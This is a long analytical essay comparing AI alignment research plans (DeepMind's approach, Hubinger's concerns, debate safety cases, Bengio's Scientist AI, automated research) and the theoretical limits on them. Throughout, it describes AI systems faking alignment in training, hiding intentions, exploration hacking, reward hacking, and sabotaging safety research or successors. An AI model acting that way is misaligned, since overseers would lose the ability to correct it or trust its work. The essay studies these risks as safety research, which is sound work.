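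Other plans avoid this difficulty because they don't need to separate values from mistakes. Uploading a person's brain would copy the person's whole policy, mistakes included, and a system that imitates a person would do the same less exactly. Copying the mistakes is a serious limitation for an AI that is supposed to do better than people, which is one reason researchers try to infer rewards. Building an agent that lets people shut it down may also require much less information about their values.

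Armstrong and Mindermann write that their result is "no reason for despair" and hope a few weak assumptions will be enough for an AI to learn the rest from data. Like Thornley's theorems about shutdown, their result is most useful for showing which assumptions a workable plan has to change.

### How much it costs to agree

In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2026) claims to have found limits on "alignment itself", not just on particular methods. Nayebi models alignment as a conversation in which people and AI systems have to reach agreement.

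Suppose a patient and an AI are considering an operation. An *objective* gives each possible state of the world a score between 0 and 1, such as how well the patient would be after the operation in that state. The patient and the AI have different information, and they may also have different *priors*, the probabilities they would assign to the states before seeing any information. The patient expects a score of 0.8 and the AI expects 0.3. When each announces its expectation, the other learns something about the information behind it and revises its own. They agree once their expectations are within ε of each other, and they must reach agreement with probability greater than 1 − δ.

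In the general case, every pair of N agents has to agree on each of M objectives, and each objective has up to D states. Nayebi proves that perfectly rational agents can do this after O(MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²)) messages. The O means the formula leaves out constant factors, so it shows how the number of messages grows but not the exact number. With two agents and one objective, the formula reduces to O(D + 1/(ε²δ²)).

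The D comes from establishing a shared prior. The rest comes from reaching agreement after that, and doesn't depend on the number of states. If yes-or-no facts define the states, each extra fact doubles D, as in these examples for δ = 0.05.

| Yes-or-no facts | D | ε | D + 1/(ε²δ²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.1 | about 41,000 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.01 | about 4 million |
| 40 | about 1.1 trillion | 0.1 | about 1.1 trillion |

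These large numbers are *upper bounds*, so the agents never need more messages than this, up to a constant factor, but they might need far fewer. To show that agreement is difficult, Nayebi needs a lower bound.

The most general lower bound covers every possible way of communicating. For some choice of objectives and priors, N agents with M objectives must exchange at least on the order of MN² log(1/ε) bits, which doesn't depend on D. Ignoring the constant factor, the bound for two agents and ε = 0.1 is about 13 bits with one objective and about 13,000 bits with a thousand, which is less than a page of ordinary text.

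The bound becomes a serious obstacle only when there are very many objectives or agents. Nayebi gives the example of each state of the world needing its own objective. If 40 yes-or-no facts describe a state, that would require about 15 trillion bits, and each further fact would double the number. But human values probably aren't that disorganized. Somebody who dislikes pain in one situation usually dislikes it in others, so one objective can cover many states.

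The number of agents matters so much because the people have to agree with one another as well as with the AI. For a hundred people and one AI, N² is about 10,000, compared with 4 for one person and one AI. A plan doesn't require this agreement if its AI serves people who still disagree, or follows whatever procedure they use to settle disputes.

### When the number of states matters

Nayebi also proves a lower bound that does include D, but only for cases where the agents establish a shared prior through a particular set of equations and no single bit in their messages shifts their evidence by more than a fixed factor. The minimum is then on the order of MN²(Dν + log(1/ε)), where ν measures how far apart their priors were. With one objective, two agents, 40 yes-or-no facts and ν = 0.1, this is about 440 billion bits.

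Nayebi considers these conditions natural, since people usually change their minds gradually. Even so, this bound is closer to Haken's than to a limit on all plans. It shows that agents who communicate in this way must exchange more information as D grows, but they might be able to agree with less if they communicated differently.

The most extreme figure in the work is for two agents with limited computing power and a shared prior, who consider one objective and must be hard to distinguish from perfectly rational agents. Even with very loose standards of accuracy, the number of steps has about 19 trillion digits. But this is again an upper bound for one procedure, so it isn't evidence that every procedure would be so slow.

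A lower bound also applies to agents of this kind, who learn about each other's beliefs by drawing random samples. If their beliefs differ only about one very rare state, they have to draw enough samples to come across it, which means around 2 × 10¹⁷ samples if its probability is e⁻⁴⁰. Nayebi concludes that reward hacking is unavoidable somewhere in a large enough space of states, because people can't sample every rare situation in which an objective might be wrong.

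This is a good argument against relying on random tests, but the model lets the agents learn about objectives and beliefs only by evaluating states and drawing samples. ARC's estimates would also use a network's internal structure, so if they work, they will avoid this lower bound much as counting avoids Haken's.

Nayebi defends the model as a best case, arguing that if agreement is hard for perfectly rational agents with clear communication, it should be harder for real people and AI systems. That follows if the real agents face the same worst case and have to reach the same kind of agreement. But the lower bounds hold for *some* objectives and priors, which Nayebi chose to make agreement difficult. A person and a language model trained on human text may start with much more in common.

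Nayebi recommends making alignment more feasible by choosing a small set of objectives, using structure in the task, and concentrating on the situations where mistakes would be most dangerous. Agreeing on the best action or a particular measure of risk, instead of the expected score, may also help. If the agents share a prior, the part of the upper bound that depends on D disappears. Nayebi proposes corrigibility as a small target. With five objectives, one person and one AI, the general lower bound would be only about 66 bits.

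So the size of Nayebi's obstacles depends on the plan. A plan to give an AI a separate judgment about every possible state of the world would be hopeless at scale, while the general bound would barely affect a plan to make the AI correctable. That bound covers all ways of communicating, but not all ways of using AI safely, because some safe uses don't require the AI and its users to agree about how good each outcome would be.

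### The comparison with P versus NP

Alignment researchers have compared their problem with P versus NP, a famous open question in computer science. P contains the problems that a computer can solve quickly, and NP contains those whose solutions it can check quickly. "Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem. A computer can quickly check that a school timetable has no clashes, but nobody knows a quick method that always finds such a timetable when one exists.

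If P and NP are different, no algorithm, including those nobody has thought of, can solve every NP problem quickly. Soares and Wyeth attribute this kind of difficulty to alignment, but complexity theorists, unlike alignment researchers, have defined both the problem and the set of methods exactly.

In an online discussion of the hard barriers to alignment, one participant pointed out that complexity theorists rarely attack P versus NP directly. They have proved that whole classes of proof techniques can't settle it, so they work on related problems that might help them get started, such as those in algebraic complexity. The participant thought alignment research was in a similar position, since many people had tried to solve the whole problem, realized they couldn't, and turned to parts where progress seemed possible.

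Theorems that exclude a class of proof techniques are called *barriers*. One kind uses an *oracle*, an imaginary device that answers a certain type of question in a single step. Many proof techniques still work if every computer has access to the same oracle. But P equals NP with some oracles and not with others, so none of those techniques can settle whether P equals NP. In *The QMA Singularity*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalls proving a similar barrier for a question about quantum computing. He calls it "not at all an insuperable barrier", although it helped explain why the question was not trivial.

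A barrier therefore rules out particular techniques. It doesn't show how hard the question would be for somebody with a new technique, or whether P equals NP. The comparison with alignment is also limited, because most failed attempts at alignment haven't been proved unworkable. Armstrong and Mindermann's result comes closest to a barrier, since it rules out a well-defined class of plans.

Beliefs about every method can be uncertain when nobody has proved them, even if they are widely held. Many researchers had assumed the *exponential-time hypothesis*, which implies that every algorithm for a standard logic problem needs time that grows exponentially with the problem's size. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), OpenAI proved the hypothesis false in late October 2026. P and NP may still be different, because a running time can grow more slowly than an exponential and still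 outgrow every polynomial.

A month later, OpenAI and Anthropic separately proved another long-standing conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, which is an algebraic version of P ≠ NP. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains it with two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers. For a grid with rows a, b and c, d, the *determinant* is ad − bc and the *permanent* is ad + bc. Computers can calculate the determinant of a large grid quickly, but Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979 that no comparably short series of additions and multiplications gives the permanent.

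新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026) reports that for more than forty years, the best lower bound for computing the permanent of an m-by-m grid of numbers was about m² log m arithmetic operations, not much more than the m² numbers in the grid. The new proofs give a lower bound that grows faster than every polynomial, and it applies to every method that uses only those operations. So mathematicians can sometimes prove that a problem is hard for a very wide class of methods. But this class doesn't include every algorithm, and P versus NP is still open.

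Specialists disagree about how close they are to settling whether P = NP. Root.cz reports that Aaronson feels for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP may not be far away. *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026) reports that Varun Kanade of Oxford thinks such a proof will require new mathematical methods.

In both cases, researchers formed a view about all possible methods without a proof, partly because known methods kept failing. They were right about the permanent and wrong about the exponential-time hypothesis. Soares and Wyeth draw the same kind of inference from far fewer attempts and with a less exact definition of the problem.

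Even a proof of P ≠ NP would not settle how hard problems are in practice, because it would concern an algorithm's performance on the hardest cases. In *Respect the P v NP Problem*, Fortnow (2026) separates the formal conjecture from the practical hope that people could solve whatever they can check. He thinks AI and other advances have already brought most of the benefits people expected if P equalled NP, while encryption remains secure. A lower bound that covered every alignment plan would have the same limitation unless it also showed that the AI systems people build and the values people have are among the hard cases.

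## Whether separate research programmes report the same bottleneck

No theorem covers every alignment plan, so evidence of a shared difficulty must come partly from where researchers on different plans get stuck. In *Plans Are Predictions, Not Optimization Targets*, Wentworth predicted that if a bottleneck is robust, more people working on different agendas will converge on it as they make progress. An outsider can check this prediction without following his research in detail.

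Wentworth's candidate was abstraction, together with the related problem of matching an AI's concepts to people's. He said that Christiano and Scott Garrabrant, known for work on embedded agents, had both moved towards it in the previous year. The Christiano example looks weaker now that ARC has mostly set aside the part of its work closest to that problem, though without solving it. A programme may therefore not be working on the problem that limits it, so a better test is what each programme's researchers say they still lack.

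### Plans that train on judgments

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's plan. AI systems help people judge a model's outputs. Developers train the model on those judgments, then look for situations where it needs more training to behave well. Monitoring and restricted access limit the damage if the model is misaligned anyway.

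DeepMind says a key challenge in "almost any alignment plan" is that people may be unable to tell good outputs from bad ones once a model is more capable than they are. For example, a person watching AlphaGo, a program that plays Go better than any human, can't easily say whether a move is good. DeepMind wants judgments as good as a person could give after understanding all the system's reasons and thinking about them for as long as necessary. One approach is to have two copies of a model point out flaws in each other's answers.

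This difficulty is central to the plan because the model learns from the judgments, including the mistaken ones. Even if the judgments are accurate, the model may behave badly in situations unlike its training. DeepMind assumes that general capabilities won't jump suddenly, which makes both problems more manageable because developers can test their methods on each new generation of models. It plans for systems that match the top 1% of skilled adults on most non-physical tasks, and leaves the new risks of superintelligence for later.

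Shah and Turner, who took opposite sides in the 2022 argument about graders, both worked on this plan, Shah as the paper's lead author and Turner as a core contributor. The plan begins with accurate judgment, which Shah considered the underlying problem. Its search for training situations that produce good behaviour in other situations is closer to the bottleneck Turner named, predicting how an AI generalizes.

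Hubinger adapted *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* from a document for colleagues at Anthropic. Developers there currently find many problems by reading what a model does, and then fix them. To prepare for models whose work people can't check this way, Hubinger wants to use AI-assisted oversight, interpretability, and *model organisms*, which are models that researchers deliberately misalign in a known way to test methods on them. Hubinger would compare alignment to inventing the steam engine if developers only had to remove bad behaviour they could easily detect. But the evidence so far doesn't rule out that alignment is as hard as the Apollo programme, because current models haven't yet posed the problems that would make it so hard.

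One of those problems is overseeing smarter systems, and another is what reinforcement learning over long periods does to a model's goals. Suppose developers train an AI to run a company and reward it for profits over several years. Money, influence and staying in operation help it earn profits, so training favours systems that seek them. Hubinger expects that enough of this training would produce an agent with consistent long-term goals. If those goals differ from the developers', the agent has a reason to behave well in training so that they don't change its goals. Rewards for results then can't correct its goals, since it earns the same rewards whatever it ultimately wants.

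Hubinger also worries that training may bring out a misaligned *persona*, a character the model learned to imitate from text. The personas that researchers had found by late 2025 were easy to catch, and often stated their bad intentions in their reasoning. Hubinger expects more capable models to be able to play characters that hide their intentions much better. In 2024 Hubinger put the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned personas at 10 to 15 per cent, about half the figure for long reinforcement learning.

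### Winning a debate honestly

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), from the UK's AI Security Institute, examines a more specific plan. It outlines a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting, for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. Developers train the agent by having two models debate, with rewards based on the verdicts of a simulated human judge, and they keep training it this way while it works. It works in an isolated data centre for perhaps 12 hours, sends out a research paper, and is then reset.

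The argument allows the agent to make some mistakes, as long as a harmful result would require many of them. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in each run, 1% of them are bad, and faking a convincing result takes 50 bad actions. A run will contain 10 bad actions on average, and if they occur independently, almost no run will contain 50. But if 1% is only the average across runs, the agent could behave perfectly in four runs and take 50 bad actions in the fifth. The limit on bad actions therefore has to hold within each run, which is one reason to continue training during use.

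Buhl and colleagues call the lack of *exploration guarantees* a "major gap" in the argument. A model learns to debate well only if it tries good strategies and gets rewarded for them. It might deliberately avoid a strong counterargument so that training never reinforces the use of that counterargument. Researchers call this *exploration hacking*. Developers would then see training level off and might wrongly conclude that the models were debating as well as they could.

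The plan needs these guarantees because it relies on good play as evidence of honesty. Developers then only have to show that the model isn't passing up large rewards, which is a much clearer task than defining scheming or detecting it directly. Buhl and colleagues list six early ideas for showing this, including training another model to predict how much reward further exploration would bring.

Debate also changes the problem of judging difficult work but doesn't remove it. The debaters break a hard question into smaller ones until they reach one that a person can judge. Random mistakes by judges should average out over training, but shared biases won't. Buhl and colleagues expect good human judgments to be among the most challenging requirements. A dishonest debater might also use an *obfuscated argument*, one with a flaw that neither side can find in a reasonable time. A newer form of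 debate may prevent this, but it gives no answer when small changes in the estimated probabilities would change the result. If that happens often, the system will be safe but not very useful.

DeepMind's document lists reducing exploration as a possible safety measure, because a model that tries fewer strategies is less likely to discover reward hacking. Buhl and colleagues take an almost opposite approach and want evidence that the model has tried every strategy likely to earn a large reward, but they add that this is much more useful when developers trust the reward. The two positions are compatible, because more exploration helps if debate reliably rewards honesty but can do harm if the reward has errors to exploit.

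### Removing the reward for results

Bengio's Scientist AI avoids the kind of training that worries Hubinger most. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes it as a system that explains and predicts the world but has no goals of its own. People could use it for scientific research, or as a guardrail that estimates the risk that another AI's action would cause harm and blocks the action if that risk is too high.

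*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes training an AI predictor without rewarding it for what happens after somebody uses its predictions. The training data also separate facts from claims, so a statement on a web page that a drug works is recorded as something somebody said. The predictor has to work out how likely the claim is to be true.

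The ideal answer to each question is a *Bayesian posterior*, the probability that results from considering every possible explanation and giving more weight to those that are simple and fit the evidence. Nobody can calculate this exactly for realistic questions, so a neural network has to approximate it. The 2025 paper compares the task to finding every mountain in the world with only an altimeter. However many peaks someone has found, they may have missed another. If the network misses the theory under which an action is dangerous, the guardrail may allow the action.

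More computing power should bring the network closer to the ideal, but developers will always have to use an imperfect version. Bengio and colleagues therefore try to show that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous network. They prove that the probability of this is at most C × R, where R is the largest share of predictors that are dangerous, before training begins, at any level of training loss, and C is the most that training can multiply that share.

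They expect R to be tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. Suppose a mental-health chatbot could cause serious harm only if its guardrail misjudged 100 messages to each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors make any given error and the errors are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The paper offers this only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence, but R could be far larger without it. If one predictor in a thousand had a single flaw that made it misjudge all such messages, R would be at least 0.001. With C at 100, the theorem's upper bound on the probability of a dangerous predictor would then be at least 10%. Nobody can calculate C or R directly in practice.

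These bottlenecks follow from the plan's main idea. The plan doesn't rely on people to approve each output, so its safety depends on how close the predictor comes to the ideal and on what the predictor's errors have in common.

The plan still faces a version of ELK. When someone asks whether the drug works, the network might estimate whether it does or whether people would say it does. Outside mathematics and science, few training examples directly show which claims are true. Bengio and colleagues expect training to favour the truth, because a single fact can explain why many people make the same claim, but say researchers still need to test this assumption. They also acknowledge that the network may contain knowledge that it can't express in words. Of all the programmes, this one comes closest to the problem that Wentworth said Christiano had moved towards.

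### Handing the research to AI

Another plan is to build an AI system safe and capable enough to do alignment research, then have it solve the remaining problems. Shah and colleagues describe this as OpenAI's focus in 2022, but they themselves see automation as a way to speed up research rather than the main aim. Hubinger calls it "a very good plan" but gives four reasons for people to keep working on the hard parts themselves.

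Automation will probably be gradual, so people may still be doing much of the research when the hard problems come up. Developers also have to align the automated researcher, which may require solving some of those problems first. If people haven't worked on the hard parts, they won't know what to ask the system for or how to tell whether it is doing well. If companies are racing each other, they may not have time to solve everything at the end.

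In *The Plan − 2025 Update*, Wentworth accepts that people will have to delegate some of the research if advanced AI arrives soon, but he still expects their own understanding to be the main limit. They will have to distinguish real progress from "slop", which looks like research but doesn't help. A plan to delegate research to AI is especially exposed to this problem because it produces research that people may not have been able to do themselves, and there is often no quick experiment to show whether it is right.

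The debate plan would help here, since its example is an AI research agent. But Buhl and colleagues exclude questions that involve value judgments, and they admit that debate may not catch a paper whose statements are all true but subtly misleading. Hubinger and Wentworth would each combine automation with other work, so someone who relied entirely on automation might identify a different bottleneck.

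### Where the programmes agree

| Plan | Main bottleneck | Why the plan has it |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's approach, in Shah and colleagues | Judging outputs that are beyond the overseers' ability | The model learns from those judgments |
| Hubinger's, in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* | Overseeing smarter systems, and the goals that long reinforcement learning produces | Developers now rely on checking behaviour, and will probably train models for long-term results |
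| Debate, in Buhl and colleagues | Showing that the models aren't avoiding good strategies | It infers honesty from good play |
| Scientist AI, in Bengio and colleagues | Approximating ideal predictions without dangerous, coordinated errors | Its safety depends on how close the predictor is to the ideal |
| Handing research to AI, as Hubinger and Wentworth describe it | Telling good alignment research from bad | People have to accept or reject work they may not be able to do |

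The clearest overlap is the difficulty of checking work that people can't easily judge, which is a main bottleneck for DeepMind, Hubinger and automated research. Debate reduces this difficulty to judging small questions correctly, and users of a Scientist AI would have to trust probabilities that nobody could check. A single advance could help several programmes. A better form of debate would help DeepMind, which proposes a similar method, and anyone who needs to evaluate automated research. It would do less to help a Scientist AI approximate the right probabilities.

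The programmes overlap less on long reinforcement learning, which is Hubinger's largest worry. Scientist AI excludes rewards for future results, and the debate plan uses reinforcement learning but limits the agent to short, isolated runs. Exploration guarantees are a concern only for the debate plan, and the rarity of dangerous predictors only for Scientist AI.

Wentworth's candidate for the bottleneck, a poor understanding of abstraction, gets only indirect support. Researchers in several of the programmes want better ways to see inside a model. Hubinger argues that a more capable model can get better at behaving well in tests without getting better at hiding its thoughts about them. Buhl and colleagues strongly expect exploration guarantees to require new interpretability methods, and Shah and colleagues say that interpretability isn't yet good enough for the uses they have in mind. Wentworth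 could count this in his favour, since he thinks a poor understanding of abstraction is holding interpretability back. But a theory of abstraction isn't the main thing missing in any of the five accounts.

### Whether repeated correction makes the problem easier

A commenter under Hubinger's post thought that alignment was much easier than expected, because developers can fail many times and learn from each failure, as engineers do when a bridge falls. Progress has been smooth, so the commenter didn't expect any single new model to gain a decisive advantage. Developers could use each aligned model to help align a slightly more capable successor. The successor would be less capable than the model supervising it for most of its training, so developers would have time to instil good values early. The commenter compared this to a proof by induction, with Claude 3 Opus as the first case.

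Hubinger agreed that this was the main hope and thought it had a reasonable chance of working, but worried about sabotage. If developers used a misaligned model for safety research, it could align its successor to its own goals and leave any takeover of the world to the successor. It might sabotage the research in simple ways, such as reversing an experiment's result, which would take little reasoning and give a monitor little to notice.

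If each handover to a new model succeeds 95% of the time, ten in a row will all succeed only about 60% of the time. If developers notice four-fifths of the failures and can retry, the figure rises to about 90%. Repeated correction can therefore help a great deal, but only with failures that somebody notices. The commenter accepted something close to this, and said it would count against the argument if models that seemed aligned could produce false safety research without visible signs.

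They also disagreed about whether each model would find its successor harder to supervise. Hubinger thought so, because capabilities were growing exponentially. Another reader replied that this depends on the unit. If successive models can complete tasks that take a person 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours, the gap grows when measured in hours but is always one doubling. The reader added that if a two-hour task were split into two one-hour parts, a model that succeeds half the time on one-hour tasks would complete it a quarter of the time and its successor half the time, which looks like a steady gap. Hubinger doubted that people could always divide tasks this way, particularly the task of overseeing a smarter system. Neither unit directly measures how well an older model can check a newer one's work, which is what the commenter's plan depends on.

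### How much the agreement is worth

Agreement between programmes is strong evidence only if they reached their conclusions separately. Suppose a programme would name a bottleneck 80% of the time if most workable plans had it, and 30% of the time if they didn't. If four of five independent programmes name it, the odds that most workable plans have it rise about fourteenfold. But if those four are repeating one shared judgment, they count as one report, and the odds fall by about a quarter.

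The research programmes are only partly independent. Geoffrey Irving, who helped invent debate as an alignment method, is an author of the AI Security Institute's paper. Its acknowledgements include Jonah Brown-Cohen, a core contributor to DeepMind's paper. The researchers also have similar systems in mind. DeepMind concentrates on methods that fit easily into current AI development, the debate plan starts from a pre-trained model, and Hubinger is writing about the models Anthropic trains. If they all expect people to supervise a language model's training, it isn't surprising that they all worry about whether people can judge its outputs. They may still be right, since a good argument can also lead researchers to agree.

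Scientist AI is the most useful comparison because its long-term plan differs most from current training. Its main bottleneck isn't human judgment of outputs, which is evidence against the idea that such judgment is the hard part of every plan. Its trouble with eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is weak evidence for that idea. Bengio and colleagues had read the earlier work on ELK, so they didn't discover the problem independently, but they do identify the step in their own design where it could arise.

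The differences between programmes don't show that anyone is mistaken. Hubinger and Bengio both think that rewarding a system for its effects on the world is dangerous. Hubinger expects developers to do it anyway, because an AI that can run a company would be valuable, so he treats the resulting danger as a problem to solve, while Bengio wants to build a different kind of system. They disagree more on the facts about imitation. Bengio and colleagues think that a model trained to imitate human text may pick up human drives such as self-preservation. Hubinger thinks that training a model only to predict text should produce a predictor rather than an agent, and that experience with larger models has mostly confirmed this.

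## How to tell an avoided difficulty from a hidden one

Bengio hopes to avoid the dangers of long reinforcement learning by building a system that doesn't need it. A sceptic can reply that anyone can say "my plan doesn't need that" about a problem they don't know how to solve. Sometimes the claim is true, as with plan 4 in the invented example. At other times the plan relies on an assumption in place of a solution, and the planner believes the assumption mainly because the plan would fail without it.

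### Planning around a convenient assumption

An organiser of planning workshops saw this happen with three junior alignment researchers. Each was trying to solve a level of *Baba Is You*, a puzzle game in which players change the rules by pushing words around. Players normally experiment as they go, but the researchers had to write a complete plan, with a probability for each step, before they moved. All three decided that their level was impossible unless some doubtful assumption about the game was true. They often said they wouldn't normally have thought it likely, then gave it about 70%. When the plan failed, they found another doubtful assumption and gave that about 70% too. Each was wrong three times, and only one ever lowered the estimate, to 60%.

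The nine failed attempts weren't independent, because each person kept returning to a level they had misunderstood. Counting each person once, all three would fail about one time in 37 if their 70% estimates were accurate. Treating all nine attempts as independent would make that about one in 50,000. The result is fair evidence that these three were overconfident at this game, but it doesn't show how often researchers make the same mistake with real plans. A later group that included more experienced people did better. One solved the level on the first attempt, and another failed but had given the plan a suitably low probability of working.

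One reader of the organiser's account objected that a puzzle is known to have a solution. Researchers who believed the puzzle could be solved only if an assumption were true could therefore validly infer that the assumption was true. They went wrong because they hadn't searched the alternatives as thoroughly as they thought. The same reasoning would be weaker in alignment, where nobody knows that a feasible solution exists. But the exercise can't show that researchers make the further mistake of taking a solution for granted, because the puzzle was known to have one.

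The puzzles are also built to mislead. The organiser agreed that they are more counterintuitive than most real problems, though clearer and probably easier. Another reader thought the misleading design made them a good comparison, because a misaligned system might look for weaknesses in a safety plan, much as a puzzle designer looks for ways to defeat the obvious solution.

Others objected to the demand for a complete plan that works the first time, because almost no real plan does, and a researcher held to that standard would throw away useful ideas too early. Defenders of the demand replied that developers may not get a second try with a system smarter than they are. How far that is true depends on how much developers can learn from weaker systems, which is one of the main disagreements among alignment researchers.

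The exercise also counts against the sceptic. The researchers wrongly believed that no solution existed without their assumption, and someone who says that every plan must solve A is making the same kind of claim. One reader described spending hours on a late level with a plan that worked except for one impossible step. The eventual solution avoided that step by taking a completely different route.

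Overestimating how likely a plan's assumption is to hold can add years to the research. Suppose that plan 4 takes 7 years but works only if a doubtful assumption holds, that researchers find out only at the end, and that they then fall back on plan 3, which takes 18 years. If the assumption is 70% likely, trying plan 4 first takes 12.4 years on average, much less than the 18 years of starting with plan 3. If it is 30% likely, the average rises to 19.6 years, but testing the assumption for a year first would cut that to 15.7. So it helps to ask somebody who hasn't seen the plan how likely the assumption is, and to test it early if their answer is much lower than the planner's.

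### Saying what the trained model should be doing

In 2021, Hubinger proposed describing a complete plan for training a safe system as a *training story*, which has two parts. The *training goal* describes what the developers want the model to be doing internally, and the *training rationale* explains why their training would produce a model that does it. This format makes it harder to leave out a difficulty, because a planner who says the model won't be a dangerous agent has to say what it will be instead.

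*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger et al., 2023) gives a training story for a plan that avoids building agents. The goal is a model that only predicts. Developers would use it to predict, for example, what human researchers would write about alignment in a world without advanced AI. The rationale is that training on text is relatively unlikely to produce an agent that pretends to be a predictor, and that interpretability might address the remaining risk.

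Writing out the goal exposed a problem that the phrase "it only predicts" would have hidden. The model has to represent the sources of its data, which the paper calls its "cameras". If it leaves open what they are, it may infer that its data come from a simulation and predict what the simulation's creator would show it. Developers can't prevent this by describing the situation they want in more detail, because a simulation could match any description. The goal therefore has to include a model that treats its cameras as particular physical things in the real world. According to the paper, developers will probably need interpretability to be confident they have such a model.

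Under the plan, developers can safely ask only for work that some group of people could do, so the plan stops working for more capable systems. Its proponents hope this work will be enough to help align the next systems.

*A distillation of Evan Hubinger's training stories*, written in 2022, applies the method to three older proposals. One was to train agents in environments that reward cooperation, then use tools to look inside their networks. The author could not complete the training goal because nobody had described an internal process that would keep an agent cooperative outside training. A proposal to train a system only on science, engineering and mathematics had the same gap. This is a newcomer's reading that Hubinger hadn't checked. But an empty training goal is good evidence of a hidden difficulty, because the planner has described good behaviour without saying what would sustain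 it.

A completed training story can still be false. The claim that deceptive agents are "relatively unlikely" is a judgment about what training produces, and a critic who thinks they are likely will reject the story at that point. But the critic and the story's proponent will at least know which claim to investigate.

### Two plans under the same four headings

All three proposals came from Hubinger's 2020 comparison of eleven. Hubinger discussed each under the same four headings and gave no numerical scores. Two of the eleven, *microscope AI* and debate, have almost opposite weaknesses. In microscope AI, developers train a model to predict a body of data, check that it isn't pursuing goals, and then study its internals to find out what it has learned. People use that knowledge to make their own decisions. In the version of debate Hubinger considered, the debaters also question each other's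 earlier statements and inspect each other's internals for signs of deception.

| Heading | Microscope AI | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Outer alignment | Perfect prediction might involve deceptive optimization, though real training may never get that far | Depends on whether honest arguments win, which is an open question |
| Inner alignment | Avoids many of the worst problems if the model has no goals, but predicting and pursuing goals may be hard to separate | Has to rule out deception while letting one side argue for things it doesn't believe |
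| Training competitiveness | Predictors are practical to train, but extracting their knowledge may not be | Self-play has worked well in games, but human judges are slow |
| Performance competitiveness | Perhaps the biggest doubt, since people still make every decision | Strong in theory |

The last entry for debate relies on a theorem that arbitrarily capable debaters who can cross-examine each other can convince a judge with limited computing power of the answer to any problem in NEXP. This class includes problems whose solutions would take exponentially long to check directly. No real model is arbitrarily capable, so debate's practical advantage may be small.

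Someone who moves from debate to microscope AI no longer depends on honest arguments winning, but has to show that better-informed people can compete with AI agents. Hubinger thought they might if advanced AI is mainly used for a small number of important decisions, such as a chief executive's, but not if it is mainly used for a vast number of small ones. Both plans also need interpretability, but a debater only has to find some evidence against its opponent, while the users of microscope AI have to detect any goal-seeking and extract the knowledge they want.

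Researchers have since studied debate much more directly. According to *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), the major obstacle was obfuscated arguments, which a 2025 protocol avoids for some kinds of problem. Experiments have also had some success. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports less reward hacking in models that learn from AI feedback, but leaves for later the tasks that no program can check, where oversight would be most valuable. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) doesn't test whether training converges, whether models explore enough, or whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that theorists should pay more attention to how a model learns to give the right answer, not only to how a judge could verify it. So Hubinger's question about whether honesty wins has become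 several narrower questions, some with partial answers.

Microscope AI has had less attention than debate as a complete plan. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) lists debate among its active research agendas but not microscope AI. The most similar agendas it lists are Scientist AI and attempts to reverse-engineer networks. The survey's website also has an entry, *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025), on using lightweight tools for immediate safety problems instead of seeking a complete account of a network. Microscope AI needs something closer to that complete account. The survey is weak evidence about microscope AI's prospects, because the reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry and a reader found invented paper titles in one section. It also lists 33 outputs on reverse engineering, so researchers haven't abandoned the work that microscope AI depends on.

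### A form for claims about the hard part

These methods suggest a short form for stating a claim about the hard part. It has entries for the plan, its intended result, its assumptions about the systems, how well the subproblem must be solved, and a finding that would move the difficulty elsewhere. The table shows the form completed for the claim that the hard part is showing that a model hasn't held back good strategies in training. Most of the answers come from the debate safety case by Buhl and colleagues.

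| Entry | Answer |
|---|---|
| Plan | Train an AI research agent through debate, and keep training it while it works |
| Intended result | The agent does research inside an AI company without sabotaging it |
| Assumptions about the systems | The agent is only slightly superhuman and can't manipulate how training changes it; judges are usually right about the small questions they decide |
| Standard | Neither debater could earn much more by playing differently, and the remaining errors are too few to add up to a disaster |
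| Finding that would move the difficulty | A test reliably catches models that researchers have trained to hold back |

The last answer builds on tests that Buhl and colleagues suggest. In one, researchers freeze one debater and keep training its opponent. If the frozen debater's reward hardly falls, that is some evidence that it wasn't holding back. But both debaters come from the same training, so the opponent may be holding back too. Before relying on the test, researchers should therefore check that it catches models they know are holding back.

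If it did, the hard part would probably become human judgment. Recent results on how much debate helps judges are mixed. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that debate made human judges more accurate, but gave weaker language models no comparable benefit in most settings and sometimes made them less accurate. Since the safety case uses simulated judges, developers would have to check that those judges respond to debate as people do.

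Changing another entry can move the difficulty without any new research. Suppose the company wants the agent to do work where a single error could be catastrophic. Retraining it after the error would be too late, so the developers would need assurance that the agent wasn't behaving well only because it was in training. Buhl and colleagues say this would be much harder to defend.

Some entries should stay blank so that a critic can see at once where the argument is weakest. For example, Buhl and colleagues think deliberate holding back is the main way that training could settle on bad play, but they call this mostly a hunch and leave the evidence box empty.

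When the planner fills in the form also matters. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes alignment safety cases for justifying a system after developers have built it, whereas engineers in safety-critical industries use them throughout a system's life. A planner who writes down before starting work which result would settle the question will find it harder to explain away an unwelcome one.

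### Comparing two theorists' accounts

Suppose one senior theorist tells a student that the hard part is robust grading, and another says it is predicting which values a given training process will produce. The student's supervisor could ask the student to fill out a form on each claim, then send both forms to the theorists so they can correct any misunderstandings.

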